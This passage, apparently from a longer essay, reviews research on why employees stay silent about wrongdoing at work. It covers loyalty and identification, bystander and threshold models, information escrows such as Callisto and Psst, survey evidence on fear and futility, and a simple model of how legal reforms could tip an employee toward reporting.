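Identifying with an organization can lead an employee to do wrong on its behalf. *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* (Umphress and Bingham, 2011) uses the term "unethical pro-organizational behavior" for unethical acts meant to benefit the organization or its members, such as hiding a dangerous defect from customers. In two field studies, *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) found that identification was linked to such behavior when employees also believed they should repay good treatment. Identification alone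 did not seem to be enough, according to *Professor*, a KSL news report on the research.

The psychologist Dominic Packer proposed in 2008 that strong identification with a group can also lead to dissent. People who identify strongly usually follow the group's norms more closely than others do. But under his normative conflict model, they are also the most likely to challenge a norm once they think it is harming the group, because they care what happens to it. Members who care less don't bother to object, or they drift away. The title of a 2009 paper by Packer gives its finding: "weakly identified members remain silent, strongly identified members dissent about collective problems".

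Dahling and Gutworth tested the model in the workplace in *Loyal rebels?* (2017). They studied constructive deviance: breaking an organization's rules with honorable intentions, to benefit the organization or the people it affects. Among employed students, those who identified more with their employer engaged in more constructive deviance only if they felt a strong conflict with its rules. Among working adults, the link appeared only in people who felt uncomfortable because of the conflict.

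It is hard for employees to tell whether their own conduct is constructive deviance or unethical pro-organizational behavior, because both involve breaking a rule to help the organization. The manager who skipped the biological test to keep up with a competitor may have thought he was defying bureaucracy out of loyalty.

### The devoted engineer

Take an engineer who has worked for a battery company for six years and is proud to work there. A week before the company launches a battery for homes, he finds a test result showing that the battery can overheat and start a fire. Fixing it would delay the launch by three months and cost $50 million. Nobody else has noticed the result, and his friend, who leads the project, would take the blame.

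Hirschman's theory predicts that the engineer will not resign over this and is more likely to complain than a colleague who could happily work elsewhere. Waytz and colleagues would expect him to keep quiet if he puts loyalty to his friend above fairness to the customers. If he also feels that he owes the company for six good years, Umphress and colleagues would expect him to be tempted to leave the result out of his summary. Packer's model predicts that he will object if he thinks the launch would hurt the company, and more readily than an engineer who is there for the salary.

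Whether he hides the result or objects would depend on what he believes a launch would do to the company. Suppose he sees a 60% chance that investigators will trace the fires to the battery, which would cost the company $200 million. The expected loss is $120 million, well above the $50 million that a delay would cost. Hiding the result would hurt the company, so he has no pro-organizational reason to do it, and under Packer's model he has a reason to speak.

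If he instead thinks the chance of anyone tracing the fires is only 10%, the expected loss falls to $20 million, and hiding the result seems to benefit the company. Packer's model could still predict that he would object, because it allows for conflict with other standards that matter to a person, such as an engineer's duty to keep people safe. But Packer's later experiments suggest that this kind of conflict is less likely to prompt dissent. People who identified strongly with their group were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals.

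Customers would suffer the same fires in both cases. Employees' loyalty to a company may protect the public only to the extent that the company would have to pay for harming people. Heavier liability for dangerous products could therefore lead some loyal employees to object, even if they gained no new protection.

The engineer's friendship complicates this, because he may be sure that a launch would be a disaster for the company and still be unable to bring himself to expose his friend. His two loyalties then conflict, and the theories about identification don't predict which one he will act on. Bergemann and Aven's results suggest that it is often loyalty to the friend. If another team had run the test, the engineer would probably find it much easier to speak.

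If his managers overrule him, he must decide whether to go to a safety agency, which his colleagues may see as siding with an opponent. In *Social Identity and Dissent*, an experimental study of left- and right-leaning Israelis, participants punished members of their own side more when they broke its norms in the direction of the other side, and those who identified strongly with their side punished them the most. The federal data don't show loyal employees avoiding outside channels for this reason, however. Among people who reported, the loyalty score did not predict whether they went outside the organization. Those who thought their organization was fair, or who said it had taught them how to report, were more likely to report internally.

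### Does an employee owe colleagues a warning?

Loyalty to colleagues can discourage reporting, but some of it may also be a duty. Someone who reported every mistake a colleague made straight to a regulator would be hard to work with, even for colleagues with nothing to hide.

The most persuasive argument for loyalty is that an employee owes a colleague a private warning before she reports him. She might be wrong. A lawyer may have approved an exception that she never saw, and he could show it to her in five minutes, while an investigation could leave him under suspicion for months even if it cleared him. If he did make a mistake, he can probably correct it faster than an agency could. Teams also depend on people admitting errors to one another, and they will stop doing so if an admission may end up in a complaint. She would also want a warning if she were in his place. Hearing him first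 is a matter of fairness as much as loyalty, and it doesn't require her to protect a wrongdoer.

The argument for warning a colleague privately before reporting him is good when he has made an honest mistake, can still fix it, and has no power over the employee who noticed it. It is weak when the wrongdoing is deliberate, because a warning gives him time to change the records, reveals who she is, and lets him plead with her, which is hard to refuse if he is a friend. If people are in immediate danger, the delay leaves them exposed to it, and nobody has warned them. The evaluator's manager already knows that the test never took place, so a private warning would tell him only who is about to report him.

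Many employees seem to give their organization a chance to respond before or while they report wrongdoing to outsiders. Of the 359 people in the federal survey who reported to someone outside their agency's own channels, 272 also told someone inside. But telling a supervisor is not the same as confronting the culprit directly, which Waytz and colleagues left to future research.

Loyalty to a colleague can't require permanent silence about a serious danger, because the people it would harm never agreed to the friendship. Silence may also harm the group. In economic games reviewed by Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015), people cooperated more and acted less selfishly when members could blow the whistle. The philosopher Robert Larmer went further in 1992 and called whistleblowing "entirely compatible with employee loyalty". This is easier to accept about loyalty to an organization, which may be better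 off without the wrongdoing, than about loyalty to a friend who will be fired.

### Appeals that present reporting as loyal

If people stay silent because reporting feels disloyal, a company could try to persuade them that it isn't. In a *New York Times* article, Waytz and colleagues suggested describing whistleblowing as an act of "larger loyalty" to the greater good, and stressing fairness in mission statements and codes of ethics. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) also see the decision as a choice between loyalties. They suggest that reminding employees of the more inclusive groups they belong to may remove some psychological barriers to reporting.

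Such appeals have some experimental support. Dungan and colleagues mention a study in which reminding people of loyalty to their group made them more willing to report unethical behavior, whereas the essays on loyalty had the opposite effect. The difference may depend on whom people thought of when they read the word "loyalty". The essays in the first two experiments set loyalty against justice, and the culprits included friends and relatives. An appeal to loyalty could therefore have either effect if it doesn't say to whom, and asking employees to be loyal to customers is safer than asking them to be loyal to the team.

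These studies measured intentions or minor reports to strangers, and Waytz and colleagues warned against expecting much from a five-minute writing task. A company's appeal to loyalty is also limited because employees who report out of loyalty will more readily tell the company about an embezzler, who costs it money, than about a hidden defect that is making it money. An appeal to concern for the people the defect could hurt seems more promising, and concern for others was the best predictor of actual reports in the federal survey.

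Colleagues may not see reporting wrongdoing as loyal, even if the person who reports it does. Loustau and Young (2026), in *Redefining Loyalty*, surveyed Republicans who supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 U.S. presidential election. The Harris supporters saw themselves as considerably more loyal to the party than the Trump supporters thought they were. Voting for the other party's candidate is a more obvious break with one's group than reporting a crime, so the difference in perceived loyalty may be smaller at work. But Trump supporters did feel warmer toward the dissenters they considered more loyal. An appeal to see reporting as loyal might therefore do the most good among the people who would keep working with the reporter, and it would have to reach them before they knew who was accused.

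## The view that employees stay silent because everyone else does

A dozen people know that the biological test never took place. All twelve could be worried about it and still say nothing, even if none of them is especially afraid, cynical or fond of the manager. On this view, they stay quiet because of what they believe about one another. Each would speak if she knew what the others thought, but she can't find out unless somebody speaks. Morrison and Milliken's climate of silence also rests on shared beliefs, but mostly on beliefs about managers and the risks of speaking up.

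If employees stay silent because everyone else does, a group can keep a secret that no member wants to keep. Better protection from punishment might do little to change this, while something as simple as a show of hands might end the silence. But three different beliefs about colleagues can produce the silence, and addressing one can strengthen another.

### Three beliefs with different cures

| Mechanism | What the evaluator thinks | What might get her to speak |
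|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Someone else will report it | Learning that nobody else will |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Nobody else seems worried, so perhaps it's fine | Learning that the others are worried too |
| Waiting for company | I'll speak if a few others do | Others speaking with her |

Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. Pluralistic ignorance means that most people privately share a concern but each believes the others do not. For example, all twelve people at a launch meeting say "fine by me" only to be polite, and each assumes that everyone else meant it.

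Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, distinguishes employees who wait for others to join them from those in pluralistic ignorance, who wrongly believe that their colleagues don't share their view. Employees who wait for others may know that their colleagues agree with them and still refuse to put their names to that view in a small group.

Suppose an anonymous poll reveals that all twelve employees are worried. This would immediately end pluralistic ignorance. It would hardly help an employee who is waiting for others to report with her, because an anonymous poll doesn't add anyone else's name to a report. An employee who had felt responsible because she thought only she was worried about the missing test might now feel less responsible, since eleven others could report it.

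### The smoke-filled room

The classic evidence comes from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. As a textbook from the community college CNM describes it, they asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some with two others. After a few minutes they let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. The essay *Bystander Apathy* gives the results:

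| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant | 75% |
| Three participants | 38% |
| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

The 38% group rate understates how much less likely each person was to report the smoke, because a report from any of the three counted. If each had kept a 75% chance of reporting, independently of the others, at least one would have done so 98% of the time. A group rate of 38% corresponds to an independent chance of only about 15% each. That is close to the 10% for people sitting with actors, so real participants seem to have discouraged one another almost as much as the actors, who had been told to do nothing, discouraged them.

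The smoke experiment can't separate pluralistic ignorance from diffusion of responsibility, because participants saw two other people stay calm but also knew that either of them could raise the alarm. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), participants could not see how anyone else reacted. They overheard what seemed to be an epileptic seizure, and believed either that they alone had heard it or that one or four other people had heard it too. Those who thought others had heard it felt less responsible and were slower to report it. So diffusion of responsibility can delay people even when they can't see others staying calm.

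Both situations occur in offices. The launch meeting resembles the smoke-filled room because everyone can see that no one else is reacting. An email about the missing test, sent to twelve people, is more like the seizure because each recipient can see the other names and assume that one of those people is already dealing with it.

### Open secrets at work

In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in organizations. They proposed that employees who are more certain that their peers also know something feel less need to tell a manager.

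Hussain and colleagues first surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, according to Maryland Smith (2019), the business school where some of the researchers worked. Employees were less willing to raise problems that they considered open secrets. This alone doesn't show that shared knowledge caused the silence, because a problem may become an open secret when a manager has made it clear that he doesn't want to hear about it. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, one with 163 undergraduates in a laboratory hierarchy and one with 440 working adults who responded to a scenario, and found the same result in both.

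The result also held in all three studies after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. This is the best reason to treat the view as an explanation separate from fear and futility. These controls are never perfect, since they depend on how well people rate their own feelings. Still, employees who feel safe and expect a manager to listen can evidently leave it to someone else to speak up.

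Hussain and colleagues expected the effect mainly where an employee's peers get on well with the manager, because otherwise it is not plausible that one of them will tell the manager. If so, an approachable manager should hear more from people who are afraid or resigned, but may hear less about problems everyone knows about, because each employee assumes that somebody else has mentioned them.

Giving employees a place to complain to each other may not help either. In Maryland Smith's *Rumors, Open Secrets and Tesla's Blind Spot*, Hussain and Subra Tangirala report that as an issue became common knowledge among frontline employees, each became less willing to take it to top management. The article suggests that online rumor mills could therefore hinder reform. An internal chat channel full of jokes about the missing test might do the same.

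These studies measured each individual's willingness to report, but a company needs only one report. If a lone witness has a 40% chance of reporting, twelve witnesses who decide independently are more likely to produce at least one report unless each person's chance falls to about 4% or lower. In the smoke-filled room experiment, individual willingness fell so far that a group was less likely to act than a person alone. Hussain and colleagues' results show that employees are more reluctant to speak up when coworkers also know about a problem, but not that a manager is less likely to hear about a widely known problem than about one known to a single employee.

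### Ten colleagues and a missing second speaker

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, presents a mathematical model of how people wait for others to act first. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before she does. At that point, the benefits to her of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

Suppose ten people in an office all know about the same fraud, and each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak before that person will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, then the person with a threshold of 1. Two people have now spoken, so the person with a threshold of 2 speaks, and so on until all ten have spoken.

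If the colleague with a threshold of 1 takes on a mortgage and now wants two others to speak first, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The boldest colleague still speaks, but everyone else needs at least two speakers and can see only one, so nobody follows. The number of speakers falls from ten to one, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

A manager comparing the two offices would probably conclude that one was in revolt and the other had a single malcontent, even though nine of the ten people in one office are exactly like their counterparts in the other.

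The example also suggests that a legal protection that affects few people can matter a great deal, depending on who they are. If a new law made the colleague with the mortgage willing to speak second again, all ten would speak, but nothing would change if it only made the most cautious person willing to speak after eight others instead of nine.

All this assumes that colleagues can see one another speak up. If the boldest person uses a confidential hotline, the confidentiality that protects her from her manager also hides her from the colleagues who would have joined her, so they still think no one has spoken.

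The nine silent colleagues in the second office would not regret speaking if all ten spoke at once, because each would have nine others speaking with her. Both silence and speech are therefore stable in that office. Cashman proves a similar result for large groups in which exposure becomes less harmful as more people take part. Even if everyone has the same information about the world and the boss, the outcome still depends on what they expect from each other.

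### Street fights, slow frauds and contagious speech

The evaluator has weeks to decide, not the minutes people have in a fire, and she can ask a colleague what he thought of the launch meeting. That should weaken pluralistic ignorance, which depends on people not talking to each other. But a skipped test looks the same every day, so waiting never becomes plainly absurd, as it does when smoke thickens. People who report smoke to an experimenter also risk only a little embarrassment at most. The laboratory results make it believable that the presence of others keeps employees quiet, but the effect could be much larger or smaller at work.

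Bystanders behave differently in real emergencies than in the laboratory. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, where at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time. Intervention was most likely when the most people were present. This could be true even if each person is more reluctant in a crowd, because a crowd has more people who might step in. Much misconduct is also harder to recognize than a street fight, and when employees are unsure whether something is wrong, a colleague's calm can easily mislead them.

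Colleagues can also encourage one another to speak up. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* reports an experiment and a study that surveyed employees repeatedly. When a coworker spoke up, observers felt more inspired and became more likely to speak up themselves. This is compatible with the voice bystander effect, because knowing that a colleague has the same information is different from hearing her use it. It suggests that a group's silence may end easily once one employee speaks up.

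Whether it helps to have more people willing to report probably depends on how many a report needs. One copy of the test log would prove that the evaluator's test never took place, so a second reporter would add little, and each of the twelve has some excuse to leave it to the others. If the only evidence is that a manager told people in private to keep quiet, it is one employee's word against his, and each additional witness strengthens the case. Cashman acknowledges that his argument works only where people become more willing to join when others take part, and he cites evidence from Hong Kong that turnout can make them less willing.

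The only direct indication in the federal surveys of how common this is comes from 1992, when 12% of silent observers said that someone else had already reported the problem. That figure excludes those who only assumed a colleague would report it.

### How an information escrow works

If employees stay silent because everyone else does, one remedy is to let them report together without first having to find each other. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed doing this through a trusted intermediary. An employee deposits her report with instructions to pass it to the authorities only if someone else names the same wrongdoer. Until then, nobody reads it or acts on it. Once a matching report arrives, the intermediary sends both.

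Ayres and Unkovic designed the scheme mainly for sexual harassment, where they saw two reasons victims hesitate to go first. A lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish. She may also be unsure whether what happened to her was misconduct, and learning that it happened to someone else would settle the question. Both reasons apply to much wrongdoing at work, and Ayres and Unkovic also suggested escrows for corporate and government whistleblowers.

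An escrow also helps investigators judge whether reports are true. After a public accusation, they must consider whether later accusers are copying it. A depositor doesn't know whether anyone else has already filed a report, so similar details in two reports are good evidence that both are true, unless the depositors colluded.

An escrow could hold back reports that would otherwise have gone straight to the authorities. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university in which 10% of victims would complain alone. They assumed that an escrow releasing reports in pairs would attract 15% of those who would otherwise stay silent and 5% of those who would have complained directly.

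| Students a professor harassed | Chance of investigation without an escrow | Chance with an escrow | Deposits never matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19% | 20.1% | 86% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 74% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 64% |

In the simulation, an escrow raised the chance of an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2% on average, though about three quarters of the deposits never found a match. An escrow was slightly worse than none when three reports were required before release, which left 97.1% of deposits unmatched, and when 70% of victims would have complained directly. The assumptions came from informally asking professors and students, so the exact figures mean little. But it makes sense that an escrow helps where several people know of the wrongdoing and few would report it alone.

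In the office of ten, an escrow that releases reports in pairs would work because the boldest colleague has already spoken. Two others each want two companions before they speak. The escrow would match them, making three speakers, and the rest would follow one by one. If the boldest colleague had resigned before saying anything, no escrow would work, whatever number of reports it required. One that required two reports would leave each depositor one companion short. One that required three would attract only the same two people, one that required four would attract only three, and so on.

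Cashman reaches a similar conclusion about a letter whose signatures stay secret until enough people have signed. It can turn a few committed people into a large group, but it doesn't work without those first few. He also finds that the secrecy is only an added burden if signing with many others offers no protection, or if there are already enough committed people to publish without it. Joint letters by AI staff also make names public, but a letter that circulates openly exposes the early signers if too few others join.

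### Matches in practice, and the cost of waiting

The nonprofit Callisto has run an escrow for sexual assault survivors at American universities since 2015. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, students placed 30.1% of their completed records in the matching system and sent 13.7% directly to their school. Of the records in the matching system, 15% found a match that year, and 10% had found one since the launch. *Callisto*, an article by the law firm D.Law, gives a much lower rate of about one in 40 survivors who opted in. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) report that the system has been open to anyone with an American university email address since October 2023. That may have spread users too thinly for many to match.

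Callisto also says that survivors who visited its website were six times more likely to report than those who did not. This is weak evidence that the website caused reports, because people who look up a reporting tool are more likely to be considering a report already. Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault*, an entry in an outside directory of programs, rates the evidence only as "Emerging".

Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024, offers a similar safe to employees of technology companies and governments. According to *Selfhood in the Shadows*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, the system checks that a disclosure comes from a real insider, encrypts and stores it, and unlocks it only when enough others have submitted reports about the same company and subject. In the first year, Psst received about 100 requests for support, and 55 employees made deposits in a test version of the safe, according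 to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. At least one of them found a match. Most users preferred to talk to a lawyer right away.

That preference might mean that having company matters less than the theory suggests. But anyone who contacts a whistleblower charity has already gone further than most silent employees, and Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN that few people know about the matching. Some whistleblowers do wait for others. Mark MacGann, who leaked more than 100,000 of Uber's records, said he waited many months, hoping that concerned colleagues would come forward first.

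Jones (2025) reports in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that technology companies increasingly divide information so that no employee sees the whole picture. Two engineers may therefore describe different parts of the same problem, which makes a match between their accounts harder to recognize but more valuable, since together they may be able to prove what neither could prove alone.

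*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) points out that a match also requires a second person to trust the same escrow. If the evaluator makes a deposit and each of the eleven others who know about the test has a 10% chance of doing the same, she has a 69% chance of a match. If only four others know, her chance is 34%.

Until a matching report arrives, the model stays on the market and nobody investigates. Deadlines for complaints may pass in the meantime, and the False Claims Act rewards only the first person to sue over a fraud against the U.S. government. The accused will also find it harder to defend himself years later, when he has lost records and forgotten details. The escrow may also fail. Callisto had to restore its matching system after a funding crisis, though it says the stored data remained secure.

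Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors go to the authorities alone at any time, and would design escrows to encourage this. For a danger like the evaluator's, the escrow could have a two-week deadline. If nobody had matched her report by then, the escrow agent would ask whether she wanted to report alone, and put her in touch with a lawyer before she answered.

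## Which barriers matter most and which of them the law can lower

An escrow can help an employee who doesn't want to report alone, but it does little for one who thinks the authorities would ignore two reports as readily as one, or who can't bear to expose a friend. A legislature that wants more people to report wrongdoing would therefore want to know which barrier silences the most employees, but the evidence supports only a rough answer. Silent employees cite futility at least as often as fear, and both more often than loyalty or the silence of colleagues. Their stated reasons may not be what stopped them, however, and researchers who compare them with people who did report rank the barriers differently.

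### The reasons silent employees give

In its 1992 survey, the Merit Systems Protection Board gave a list of possible reasons to federal employees who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it. They could mark as many as they liked.

| Reason for not reporting | Share who marked it |
|---|---|
| Nothing would be done | 59% |
| Fear of retaliation at work | 33% |
| Too great a risk | 28% |
| Fear that their identity would come out | 20% |
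| Not enough evidence | 15% |
| Not sure whom to tell | 14% |
| Someone had already reported it | 12% |
| Nothing could be done | 10% |
| Not wanting to get coworkers or supervisors in trouble | 10% |
| Not serious enough | 6% |

Far more people thought that nothing would be done than that nothing could be done, so most of them seem to have believed that someone could fix the problem but would choose not to. According to the GAO, futility was also the leading reason in 1983, given by 53% of those who saw wrongdoing and did not report it.

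In newer surveys, workers cite fear about as often as futility. The Institute of Business Ethics, a British organization, surveyed more than 12,000 workers in 16 countries for *Ethics at Work 2024* (2024). Of those who had kept quiet about misconduct, 34% feared that nobody would correct it and 34% feared for their job. Among the 753 British respondents, the figures were 42% and 40%, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees 'fear retaliation' as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*. If about a quarter of them had known of misconduct, as in the whole survey, fewer than 70 had stayed silent, so a single person could account for the difference. Kemp, in *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*, gives similar results from Gallup's American survey, in which 22% expected no action and 20% feared retaliation. Another 9% had reported something before and had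 a bad experience, which could have led them to expect either inaction or retaliation.

Futility may have led fear by more among federal employees because most of what they had seen was waste, where less is at stake. The lead may also come from the Board's questionnaire, which split fear into three reasons. The published figures don't show how many people marked more than one of these, so the share who marked at least one could be anywhere from 33%, if the same people marked all three, to 81%, if nobody marked more than one.

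In 2010, the Merit Systems Protection Board asked all respondents to imagine seeing wrongdoing. Doubt that reporting would achieve anything was again much more common than fear of dismissal, but loyalty and the belief that others had already reported the problem appeared to matter much more than in 1992. Of the respondents, 33% said they would be concerned about getting someone in trouble, and 34% said that believing someone else had already reported the problem would affect them. Slightly more people worried about their relationships with coworkers (41%) than about being suspended, demoted or fired (37%). However, these employees were predicting what they would do, while those in the 1992 survey had seen wrongdoing and were explaining why they hadn't reported it.

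### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

To show that a belief keeps people quiet, researchers have to find that it is less common among people who report wrongdoing than among those who don't. Suppose 100 employees see a fraud, 50 report it, and 30 of the silent 50 say they expected nothing to happen. If 30 of those who reported expected the same, the belief doesn't explain who reported, but if only five did, it probably does. The Board asked only silent observers why they had not reported, so its 59% fits either case.

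Dungan, Young and Waytz compared people who had reported wrongdoing with people who had not, and found that fear of reprisal did not predict who had reported. But their analysis may have hidden much of the effect of fear, because it held constant, among other factors, whether people wanted anonymity and protection before reporting. Wanting these did predict silence, and people mostly want them because they are afraid.

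Some causes of silence don't show up in employees' answers because employees aren't aware of them. An employee who wrongly thought her colleagues weren't worried won't give that as her reason for staying silent. She is more likely to say that the problem didn't seem serious. So the low figures for colleagues' silence are poor evidence of how often it keeps employees from reporting.

Removing one reason for silence may not lead an employee to report. An employee who cites both fear and futility might speak up if either went away, or only if both did, and her answers don't show which.

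The percentages can hide progress because they cover only people who stayed silent. In the Institute of Business Ethics surveys, 34% of this group cited fear and 34% cited futility in both 2021 and 2024. Over the same period, the share of people aware of misconduct who spoke up rose from 57% to 64%. The share of those aware of misconduct who stayed silent and cited fear therefore fell from about 15% to 12%.

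### Speaking up and holding back

The surveys of why employees don't report wrongdoing seem to conflict with a large body of research on everyday silence. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) is a meta-analysis that examined whether voice and silence are opposites. It covered 162 papers, according to Psych Safety's summary. The studies measured how often employees spoke up and how often they stayed silent, according to Research Square.

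How often employees speak up and how often they hold back were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.15, so one explains only about 2% of the variation in the other. This can happen because an engineer who notices many problems may raise ten and keep quiet about five, while a colleague who notices none has none to raise or keep quiet about.

Sherf and colleagues also found that voice was more closely related to perceived impact, the belief that speaking up makes a difference, while silence was more closely related to psychological safety, the belief that one can raise a problem without being punished or humiliated. They found the same pattern when they followed a panel of employees over six months.

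So fear seems to explain silence in general better than futility does. A single case of wrongdoing is different because the evaluator either tells someone about the skipped test or she doesn't, and every reason to speak counts against every reason to stay quiet. Expecting no impact could silence her even if it does little to explain how many minor complaints her colleagues keep to themselves.

Sherf and colleagues' finding gives managers a reason not to assume that employees who offer many suggestions are withholding nothing. A company that persuades employees that their ideas count may get more ideas and still never hear about a falsified report. The finding is also mildly encouraging for anti-retaliation law, which tries to make speaking safer. But psychological safety includes freedom from humiliation, and most statutes don't forbid minor slights such as eye-rolling.

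### What predicts intentions and what predicts reports

Most whistleblowing researchers ask people what they would do, because people who have faced the decision are hard to find. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in all, and found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to what people said they would do than to what they had done.

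A researcher who ranks barriers by their effect on intentions will probably overstate their effect on actual reporting. In the federal survey, loyalty was the strongest factor in hypothetical reports but a weak one in real reports. Part of the difference may come from how intentions and real reports are measured. People who rate their beliefs and their likely behavior in the same questionnaire tend to make their answers agree. Real reports are also usually recorded as a yes or a no, which limits how strong a correlation can be.

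Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, points out that the meta-analysis combined studies with different designs and, for several factors, lacked data on either intentions or actions. Oelrich used one questionnaire to measure both among 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current company, and they said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and said whether they would report it.

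A little over 40% of people who had faced a real case had reported it. Each extra point of fear on a five-point scale was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the chance of a real report. In imagined cases, the effect on the same scale was only a quarter as large. This reverses the general pattern in the meta-analysis and suggests that people who imagine reporting underestimate how much fear would affect them.

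The difference between real and imagined cases may partly result from how the answers were scored, though. Oelrich scored real decisions as either 1 or 5, while people who imagined a case could choose any score from 1 to 5. When Oelrich compared real decisions with only the hypothetical answers "very likely" and "very unlikely", fear had almost the same effect in both. The fear score also includes doubt that anyone would investigate the case thoroughly, so it doesn't separate fear from the belief that reporting is futile.

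Oelrich also asked employees whether their company had a compliance officer, a code of conduct and training, and whether a colleague caught taking a bribe would probably get a written warning or have to answer to management. Employees whose companies had more of these five measures were more likely to have reported wrongdoing, but they were no less afraid. They may have reported it because they expected the company to act. If so, companies can get more reports without first removing fear. But companies that take compliance seriously may also differ in other ways that encourage people to report.

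### Thirty people who reported anyway

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews, press reports and academic sources to judge which deterrents each person had faced.

| Deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
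|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organization | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Fear of social consequences deterred between 47% and 77% of these people, fear of retaliation between 43% and 83%, and distrust of follow-up between 40% and 83%, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the cases give no reason to rank one of these barriers above the others.

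A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't help much, because all 30 people reported. Suppose 200 witnesses are afraid, and another 200 doubt that anyone would act. Fear keeps 180 of the first group silent, and doubt keeps 100 of the second group silent. That leaves 20 frightened witnesses and 100 doubtful ones who report. A researcher who studied only those 120 people would conclude that doubt was the bigger deterrent, although fear had silenced 80 more people.

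The same problem affects the finding that only two of the 30 worried about harming their organization. People who worry a lot about that may never end up on a list of whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes no silent witnesses. They collected what data they could about colleagues who had said nothing, but considered them too sparse and imprecise to publish. The lists also favor famous cases, and famous whistleblowers may have faced more retaliation than most.

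The cases show that people can report despite these deterrents. At least 26 of the 30 appeared to have a moral motive, although many also had others, and at least ten seemed to hold a grudge. People like to describe their own motives as moral, so Beri and Baker compared accounts from several sources to try to correct for this. If they are right, any explanation of the decision to report has to include something an employee gains from speaking even if nothing changes.

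### A rule for one employee's decision

The earlier formula for futility puts all of an employee's costs into a single number, *C*. Splitting them up makes it easier to see which of them a law could reduce. In this version, she reports if

*pV* + *M* > *q*(*L* − *wA*) + *S* + *K*

The left side is what she expects to gain by reporting, and the right side is what she expects to lose. The values below are invented.

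| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that her report leads to correction | 0.1 |
| *V* | Value of correction to her | 100 |
| *M* | Moral relief from having spoken, whatever happens | 10 |
| *q* | Chance of formal retaliation, such as dismissal | 0.3 |
| *L* | Her loss if that happens | 200 |
| *w* | Chance that she then wins a legal claim | 0.1 |
| *A* | The award if she wins | 200 |
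| *S* | Social cost, such as shunning or lost friendships | 30 |
| *K* | Other costs, such as time and worry | 10 |

Suppose the evaluator sees a 10% chance that reporting will lead to a correction worth 100 points to her, for an expected gain of 10. Moral relief adds another 10, bringing the total gain to 20. If she is dismissed, she loses 200 points but has a 10% chance of recovering them, so her average loss is 180. The chance of dismissal is 30%, which makes the expected loss 54. Social and other losses bring the total loss to 94, which exceeds the gain, so she stays silent.

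| What changes | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 94 | No |
| *w* rises to 0.5 | 20 | 70 | No |
| *p* rises to 0.7 | 80 | 94 | No |
| Both rise | 80 | 70 | Yes |
| *q* falls to 0 | 20 | 40 | No |

Greatly improving either her chance in court or the chance of correction wouldn't be enough to make her speak, but improving both would. If a legislature improved only her chance in court, she would still stay silent, and legislators might conclude that the reform was useless even though it had brought her 24 points closer to speaking. Even if the law could prevent all formal retaliation, she would stay silent, because she would still be risking friendships and free time for a 10% chance of success.

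Legal reform alone would be enough for a colleague with a stronger conscience, for whom moral relief is worth 65 points instead of 10. His expected gain is 75, so he stays silent when his expected loss is 94 but reports when better courts reduce it to 70. Most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a moral motive, so people like him may account for many of the additional reports that a better law produces.

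The rule oversimplifies the decision. It treats an award as cancelling a loss, but the loss comes at once and the award may take years. Someone with a mortgage may care far more about avoiding dismissal than these averages suggest. The terms also affect one another. An employee who hears that her company suppressed a colleague's report and then forced the colleague out will lower *p* and raise *q* and *S*. The rule also applies only to someone who has already noticed the problem, judged it wrong and decided that it might be up to her to act.

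### Which terms the law can change

Each barrier corresponds to one or more terms in the rule.

| Barrier | Terms | Legal changes that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Formal retaliation | *q*, *L*, *w*, *A* | Larger fines lower *q*; quick reinstatement lowers *L*; longer deadlines and easier proof raise *w*; higher damages raise *A* |
| Informal retaliation | *S* | Anonymous channels |
| Futility | *p* | Duties to investigate and reply; a regulator with enough staff |
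| Loyalty | *V*, *M*, *S* | A duty to report |
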